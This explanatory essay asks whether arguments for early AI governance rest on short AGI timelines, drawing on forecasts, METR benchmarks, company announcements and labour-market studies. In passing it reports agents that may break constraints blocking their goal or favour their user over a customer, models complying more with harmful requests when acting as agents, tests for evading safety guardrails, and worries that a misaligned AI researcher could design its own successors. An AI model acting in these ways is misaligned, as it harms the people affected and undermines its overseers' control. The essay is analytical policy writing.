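# Does the Case for Early AI Governance Depend on Short AGI Timelines?

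## What is the disagreement about?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, oversight bodies and public programmes that shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Many people who want more of it soon argue that AI will match people across most kinds of work within a few years, and that governments have to be ready. Others want similar laws but don't rely on that forecast, because they think the AI systems already used in offices and on networks are reason enough. A third group wants to prepare because it thinks nobody can know when such AI will arrive. The disagreement is about how much of the case for acting now would still hold if the forecast of an early arrival turned out to be wrong.

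Mandatory incident reporting appeals to people with opposite expectations about when human-level AI will arrive. It requires a company to notify a public authority if its AI system breaks into another firm's network, for example, or empties a customer's account by mistake. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2028 likes the rule because small failures now may be the only warning of large ones soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years off likes the rule because today's kind of system will be in use for a long time, and nobody can fix faults that companies keep secret. They may still disagree about the details. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use AI, calls for a law requiring AI labs to publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of later AI. Such reports matter a great deal to the person who expects human-level AI soon, but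 rather little to the one who thinks it is decades away.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. Other definitions differ in ways that matter to any argument about dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, whether or not anyone pays for those tasks. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, uses the term for AI that is not confined to a narrow domain and can generalise to new situations. A system could meet Schneider's definition long before it could do most paid work.

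A timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AGI will arrive. People often use the word more loosely. The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who compare timelines often have different milestones in mind, such as fully automating AI research or automating every task a person can do on a computer.

Early governance means laws, standards, oversight bodies and public programmes that are in place before the harms they address are widespread or proven. Whether a measure is early depends on the harm, so a rule on AI agents that takes effect in 2027 could be early for harms from AGI but late for harms from the agents themselves.

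### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An agentic system, or agent, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. Most current agents contain the same kind of language model as a chatbot. They differ from chatbots partly in how well the model plans and checks its own output, and partly in the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold.

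An online purchase, which earlier systems could not complete, shows how an agent works. A chatbot asked for a printer under £150 returns a paragraph of advice. An agent treats the same request as a goal. It plans the steps (search, compare, check delivery, pay) and calls a tool, such as a web browser, for the first one. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. If the first shop has sold out, the agent changes the plan and tries another. This loop continues until the agent completes the task or reaches a limit on time or computing. To complete the purchase, the agent spends money without a person approving that particular payment.

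Long tasks also need memory. The 2022 version of ChatGPT could take in about 4,000 words, according to Schneider, whereas current models handle millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The harness condenses older material to make room. Agents can also store notes on past attempts and rewrite their own instructions. The underlying model mostly stays the same, because continuous retraining is still unsolved.

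Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw the distinction by separating the user's "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, from the agent's "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it, which can include recruiting other AI systems as assistants. They trace the unpredictability of agents to solution autonomy. An agent might, for example, favour its user's aims over a customer's interests, or break a constraint that blocks the goal. Autonomy comes in degrees. The five-level scale that Schneider adapts puts chatbot-type generative AI at the second-lowest level and agents at the three levels above it, which range from multi-step work under human supervision to fully independent operation.

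A model that behaves well as a chatbot may not behave well as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known measure here is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent will complete with a given reliability. For most of its more than 100 tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time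 at which that chance is 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take a human expert, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success was not 50% on every two-hour task.

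By May 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and that the doubling time in the original plot was four months. At that pace the time horizon grows eightfold in a year. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models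 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, however, that shift equals only about five months of progress.

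The larger doubt is whether success on well-defined, checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. The best evidence on this comes from inside companies. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on four- to eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Performance ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data of this kind with the benchmark trend and concludes that the trend badly overstates what agents can do in practice, by a margin that grows every month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Agents are therefore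 improving quickly at real work too, but from a lower starting point than the benchmark trend suggests.

AI use has spread quickly and unevenly. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week in February 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In some countries over half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. Those figures include the use of plain chatbots. Inside the AI companies, people use agents every day. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that number comes from informal polls and interviews.

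None of this is AGI if AGI must be able to do most economically valuable work, but it is clearly enough for agents to do useful things and cause damage on their own.

### Three arguments for acting early

Argument A starts from the forecast.

- A1. AGI is likely to arrive within a few years.
- A2. AGI would be very dangerous if it arrived without effective governance.
- A3. Governance has a long lead time: years can pass between the decision to build a law or institution and the point at which it works in practice.
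- So governments should start now.

Support for A1 grew louder in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Most people who worry about such things still think in terms of years rather than months. The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside the company. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders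 cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. For A1 to hold, the acceleration would also have to continue and extend well beyond coding.

A3 is a problem for anyone with very short timelines. If AGI is one year away and a new agency needs four years to become competent, the agency will come too late. In that case, A supports only what governments can do within months.

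Argument B has no forecast in it.

- B1. Agents in use now create problems for workers, for security and for institutions.
- B2. Present rules do not handle those problems.
- B3. New rules, standards or programmes would handle them better, at an acceptable cost.
- So governments should act now, whatever happens with AGI.

People who make this argument often leave B3 unstated, but B fails without it. Shehu, in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, makes the institutional case from experience as chief AI officer of a large public university. She calls AGI largely a distraction and worries instead about institutions handing over small decisions, as when a scheduling assistant that used to propose meeting times begins to confirm them. These institutions need years to revise a curriculum, while AI models change in weeks. Reed and colleagues see a legal difficulty, because regulators hold firms responsible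 on the assumption that the firms' staff can foresee and control what happens, and agents weaken both foresight and control. Rules written for agents are still rare, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) identifies only one dedicated framework, Singapore's. That is evidence of a gap in specialised rules, which is a weaker claim than B2, since general law might cover much of what agents do.

Argument C takes ignorance about the date as its starting point.

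- C1. Nobody knows when AGI will come.
- C2. Being unprepared when it comes would cost more than preparing too soon.
- C3. Waiting will not settle the date early enough to leave time for preparation.
- So governments should prepare now.

There is decent support for C1. Forecasts have moved earlier across several methods, yet people with similar training, in the same organisations and using the same data, often reach very different conclusions, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some people with short timelines reason similarly. thezvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but rejects both plans that assume more time than that and plans that fail if it takes longer. This is advice to make plans that work for a range of dates, and it does not establish C2. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma"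 in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They do not rank these two risks, so ranking them, as C2 does, needs a further argument.

A1 and C1 are in tension. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2030 cannot honestly assert A1, but can still defend a version of C, because a one-in-five chance of a very large loss may justify precautions.

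### Whether to govern, and how hard

People on all sides tend to conflate whether governance is justified at all with how strong and urgent it should be. To justify some governance, it is enough to show a real problem and a measure that reduces it without undue burden. A critic who refutes the 2027 forecast weakens the case for emergency measures but may leave the case for incident reporting intact. Documenting the harm that agents do today supports rules on agents, but an advocate would need much more to justify halting the development of new models.

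The 2026 dispute over a slowdown belongs to the second question. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed. A person can oppose the slowdown and still favour substantial regulation.

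Governance measures differ in how much their value depends on when AGI arrives. A timeline-robust measure is worth adopting whether AGI arrives in two years, in thirty or never, while a timeline-contingent measure is worth adopting only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Incident reporting looks timeline-robust, and a long halt to development looks more timeline-contingent.

### An older split, and a proposal for living with it

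The disagreement predates AI agents. By the late 2010s, AI policy researchers were roughly divided between those who studied harms they could already observe, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worried that much more capable systems might one day threaten whole societies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) thought this division was partly a matter of perception but could become real. They linked it to different tolerances for uncertainty and to a dispute over whether policy made today could still be relevant to AI several decades later. They also feared that politicians would come to see a divided field as a set of interest groups. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 left behind a caricature of the field. They found a more hopeful example in the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, kept to a few concrete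 goals, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps use an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. It suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable for now and a shared practical problem is urgent. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement would let both camps support the same AI reporting law without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

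The device helps much less in deciding how strict a law should be, because people's reasons for supporting it matter again. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 will judge a year's delay very differently from someone who expects it in 2070.

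## How much of the case rests on AGI coming soon?

Argument A is strongest when its advocates explain why AGI would arrive fast as well as soon. They say that AI companies are automating their own research. A model that writes most of a company's code lets the researchers run more experiments. Those experiments produce a better model, which takes over more of the research, eventually including deciding which experiments are worth running. If this works, a company might go within months from an AI that assists its researchers to one that beats the best human experts. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger would then have almost no time to respond.

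### The argument from automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has worked this out in the most detail. Its first milestone, an Automated Coder, exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that the second milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

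The group's policy proposals also depend on beliefs beyond its forecast. The group thinks companies are not on track to align such a researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. A misaligned one would design its own successors. The group also thinks China could probably steal the training recipe. It therefore wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

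Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a milder version of the argument in a July 2026 essay. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and said it was "probably only a few short years away", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He proposed a US standards body for the most advanced models, funded largely by industry and overseen by the federal government. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and the body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats and attempts to get round safety guardrails. It would update the tests every quarter. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body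 could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Only the slowdown depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Hassabis also pointed out that models already pose cybersecurity risks (Argument B) and that nobody knows for sure what will happen next (Argument C). Testing models for hacking ability before release would be useful even if AGI were decades away.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, collects several replies from people who worry more than Hassabis does and thought he had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the proposed body would find out whether models are dangerous without any plan for what to do if they are. He also complained that Hassabis's remark that "experts disagree" leaves out how much they disagree, since some put the chance of total catastrophe near 5% and others at 50% or more. People who agree on A1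 can thus want very different laws because they disagree about A2.

Dario Amodei has given nearer dates. At Davos in January 2026, he projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic, his company, has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of that at around 6%, in a post that predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. The same researcher thinks society is massively underprepared for such systems, so it is possible to reject the most aggressive dates and still find the preparations far too slow.

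### What a short timeline adds

Rules based on present harms mostly let development continue while people find and repair the damage. Licensing, pauses and emergency powers need a stronger justification. Licensing stops a company from acting until an official approves, which makes most sense where a single mistake could be too big to correct. A pause harms everyone who would have benefited from better models. Emergency powers let a government skip the usual scrutiny, which is hard to defend for an emergency that might be forty years away.

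Suppose governments halt the training of more capable models throughout 2027. If a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise have appeared that autumn, the halt might double the time left for safety work. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2060, the halt adds one year to the 33 already available, and researchers spend that year studying models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. The drawbacks of the halt in 2027 are much the same in both cases.

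Some of the urgency that people attribute to short timelines comes from how fast they expect AI to advance once AI research starts to automate itself. If that automation will at some point happen within months, governments need monitoring and legal powers in place beforehand, whether it starts in 2027 or 2045. Short timelines add a reason to use those powers now.

### How the question changes the date

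RAND, a US policy research organisation, reviewed the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers report finding wrong citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims in the drafts, and each coauthor then checked every reference. The review also recommends keeping forecasters independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is slightly awkward given its use of AI companies' models.

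In the latest large expert survey it cites, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, down from 2060 in the equivalent survey a year earlier. The median for the full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. The AI researchers surveyed answered in 2023, before any of today's agents existed, so the survey is weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

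The RAND review gives two explanations for the 69-year gap between the two medians. Its summary says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, in which case both dates could be right. Its methods chapter attributes the gap to how the survey framed the question, which would mean that the researchers surveyed had no stable opinion to report. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

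The review defines the 2047 milestone in two ways. In the summary, it is AI that outperforms humans at every task. Elsewhere, it is AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far easier. If the researchers had the harder milestone in mind, their median forecast for AI that can do most economically valuable work should be earlier than 2047.

The table sets these dates beside some others. The first four rows come from the RAND review.

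| Forecast | What would have to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 |
| Models based on computing power, with updated trends | AGI, or AI that transforms the economy | Around 2030 |
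| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers than human ones | 2027 |

The Metaculus median was about 2070 as recently as 2020. A forecasting site needs a question that someone can settle, so it tends to use a narrower and easier test than AGI in the broad sense, which gives earlier dates. Economists tend to have a later event in mind, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

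### Why nobody has scored an AGI forecast

The RAND review finds no resolved AGI forecasts, so there is no way to check whether forecasters are well calibrated on AGI, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus does well on short-term questions, but that skill may not carry over to AGI. In one tournament, expert forecasters and specialists still disagreed about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

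There is also limited evidence that people have long tended to predict AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. The 2047 median fits this pattern, since it came from a survey taken in 2023, 24 years earlier.

The AI Futures Project's milestones will be hard to score too. They depend partly on whether a company would rather lose all its researchers than its AI, and no company is likely to fire them all to test this. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if governments accept the argument and impose a pause, nobody will learn whether the date was right.

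The interim predictions in *AI 2027* have come closest to being scored. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They were grading their own predictions, and a different way of averaging would have given a mean of 75% in February. Still, few forecasters in this field have made predictions specific enough to grade.

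### How the forecasters changed their minds

The group has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later within a year. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, said that Kokotajlo and his coauthors now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the same article that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

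By spring the dates were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons, and another was that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

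In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their method because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing uplift minus one from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

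The answer is sensitive to the inputs. METR had measured uplift of at most 1.2, probably an underestimate, in a study that it considered biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which moves the date 18 months earlier, to late 2027. The uplift that staff reported is probably too high.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their simple extrapolations now place the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

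Several of these methods rely on data about one company, which makes their agreement less impressive. The group's record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. The surprise is evidence for earlier dates, but also evidence that the model describes AI progress badly. The group looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion.

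All this makes AGI in 2027 a serious possibility. A1 is the stronger claim that AGI is likely within a few years. For now, that claim rests on a trend inside AI companies that outsiders can only partly check.

### The announcements of September 2026

While some forecasters were debating whether AGI would arrive around 2027 or 2047, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to others to decide whether Astra met their own definition, adding "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

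Within days, Jensen Huang also declared that AGI had arrived. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, reports that he did so on X in response to news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes his commercial interest and that he had already announced AGI once that year. He made the earlier announcement in March, in answer to an interviewer who defined AGI as a system able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang qualified that claim by saying that the company would not have to last and that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

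Neither man showed that AI can do most economically valuable work at human level. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI in nearly those terms. Astra does not clearly meet that definition, since OpenAI's agents were still failing most of the company's longer research tasks in October. A few days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI a very poorly defined term. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

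The announcements are awkward for anyone who argues that governments must act before AGI. If Brockman is right, the deadline has passed; if he is wrong, advocates must first win an argument about the definition of AGI against people who can always choose another one. Courts would face the same dispute over a law that took effect "when AGI arrives." Parts of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once depended on AGI, but Brockman told reporters that the term was no longer tied to any contractual trigger.

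Argument A can survive this if its advocates replace AGI with something more specific. For example, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing because the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It then limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could make these decisions without settling whether Astra was AGI. Hassabis's proposal similarly uses benchmarks, which the standards body would keep updating. The AI Futures Project's milestones are also more specific than AGI, but a regulator would struggle to enforce a rule that depends on whom a company would prefer to fire.

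### Should policy rest on AGI at all?

Some critics would drop AGI from the policy argument altogether, partly because they worry about credibility. *AI 2027* reached the top of the US government, and Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview in May 2025. The forecasters say they were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. But the year was in the title, and newspapers treated the January revision as a change of mind. A minister who followed the headlines would have gone from less worried in January to alarmed in November.

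A forecaster who gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving in 2027 has not made a mistake if it doesn't arrive that year. Forecasters also should not hide a change of mind to look consistent. A missed date is mainly a problem for people who treated the probability as a deadline. If officials used the date to justify a law or budget, that justification is gone once the date passes, and people take the next warning less seriously even if the evidence for it is better.

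Another objection is that the term AGI is no longer useful. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told The Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go. Current systems are already fairly general, so the term no longer marks a clear boundary. This counts against using AGI as a legal threshold, but it doesn't reduce the danger of automated research, which depends on what the systems can do.

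Critics also say that talk of AGI draws attention away from problems that exist now. Shehu, for example, complains that universities were quietly handing over small decisions while people debated AGI. Observer makes a related point about businesses, estimating that even if all AI progress stopped, the systems already in use would take more than a decade to work their way through institutions and labour markets. Attention to AGI seems likely to crowd out such problems when the remedies differ, as a pause on new models differs from help for displaced workers, but this is less obvious when the remedies overlap. Hassabis wants his standards body because he thinks AGI is close, yet its first job would be to test for hacking abilities that models already have.

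Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that even "long" timelines have become short, so doubting the early dates is not a reason to dismiss the subject. The forecasts support this. The Metaculus median moved 37 years closer between 2020 and early 2026. The 2047 median, which now sounds sceptical, would mean that AI outperforms people at every task within the working life of someone who is 40 today.

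A commenter on Toner's post argued that the burden of proof still lies with people who expect AGI soon, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe current approaches would achieve it. This is a stronger objection to forecasts of AGI by 2027 than to forecasts of AGI by 2047, because two decades leave plenty of time for approaches nobody has tried yet.

If AGI is about twenty years away, the long lead time in A3 is much less of a problem, and Argument A supports building expertise, testing and legal powers at roughly the normal pace of government. It gives little support to a pause in 2027, and anyone who wants one on these grounds has to defend an early date for AGI.

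## Do the effects of AI agents on jobs already call for new policy?

Argument B depends on harm that people can measure today, regardless of when AGI arrives. The evidence of harm to jobs is narrower than the public debate suggests. US unemployment was 4.1% going into November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026), and researchers have not yet found an economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. Several do find that employers have cut back on hiring young people for the office work that AI does best. They disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and hardly any of their data separates the effects of agents from those of chatbots.

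### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a large language model could do. A high score does not mean that anyone in the job uses AI.

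Their August 2026 revision finds no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The headline figure of 19% comes from those two numbers. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their number had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed jobs. The difference of 21 is 19% of 110.

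Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. That growth made up for most of the loss in more exposed jobs, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened by four percentage points in a year, from 15% in data up to July 2025.

Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Base pay has barely diverged, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

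### What else could have caused it

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression to test whether this explains the fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Without controls, that employment fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the figure unchanged, leaving out technology firms hardly changes it, and controlling for remote work lowers it to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts and found that remote work explains considerably more.

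Education is a bigger problem. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9, with a standard error of 5. In a second sample of firms, the estimate falls to 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI may be best at replacing what people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. Or something else may have hit young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. The economists cannot tell which from the payroll records, so they treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

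The exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations during the pandemic, but have lost about 30 since mid-2020. By late 2022 the fall had erased the pandemic gain. It then continued for more than three years, and the further 17 points took the exposed occupations well below their 2018–19 position. This is decent evidence that the fall was more than a reversal of the pandemic boom, but it doesn't distinguish AI from other possible causes.

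The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than the rest. The gap therefore looks real in private-sector offices, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

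Europe shows similar patterns, and their causes are just as hard to identify. In Britain, monthly hires of people under 25 fell by about a third, from 516,000 in May 2021 to 340,000 in February 2026, according to News Anyway's *ONS new payroll series shows UK hiring and job leaving rates* (2026). The decline looks steeper because the comparison starts at the peak of the post-pandemic rebound. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) thinks inflation, interest rates and AI all probably contributed, and says it would need data on which firms use AI to work out AI's share.

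In Sweden, the trade union confederation LO found that registered unemployment rose 47% between November 2022 and July 2026 in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 10% in moderately exposed ones. Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* notes that an economic downturn also began in 2022. A study of job adverts by the credit insurer Coface found weaker demand for exposed occupations in France, Germany and Sweden. Dagens PS's *AI:s framfart märks redan i Sverige* reports that in France this included jobs requiring more than four years' experience, which does not fit the American finding that experience protects people.

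### Studies that find little or nothing

The most careful study that found little effect is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in earnings for people who took up chatbots with the change for people who did not, and so removes any steady difference between the two groups. Two years on, they rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, for workers and for whole workplaces. The result holds for heavy users and for early-career jobs.

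The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, adds that most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives and that workers reported being more productive. Employers were mainly reorganising tasks, for example by making staff responsible for checking AI output.

The Danish and American results can both be right, because they compare different things. If employers across an occupation stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work, firms with and without chatbots cut back together, and comparing them shows no difference. People who are never hired also have no earnings to track. But the Danish result for workplaces is harder to explain in these ways, since a workplace that hired fewer juniors should record fewer hours.

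The Yale Budget Lab looked for disruption in the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most threatened occupations should shrink. The Lab's October 2025 study found broad stability 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. This agrees with the Stanford finding of no general displacement, but it is weak evidence about 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample.

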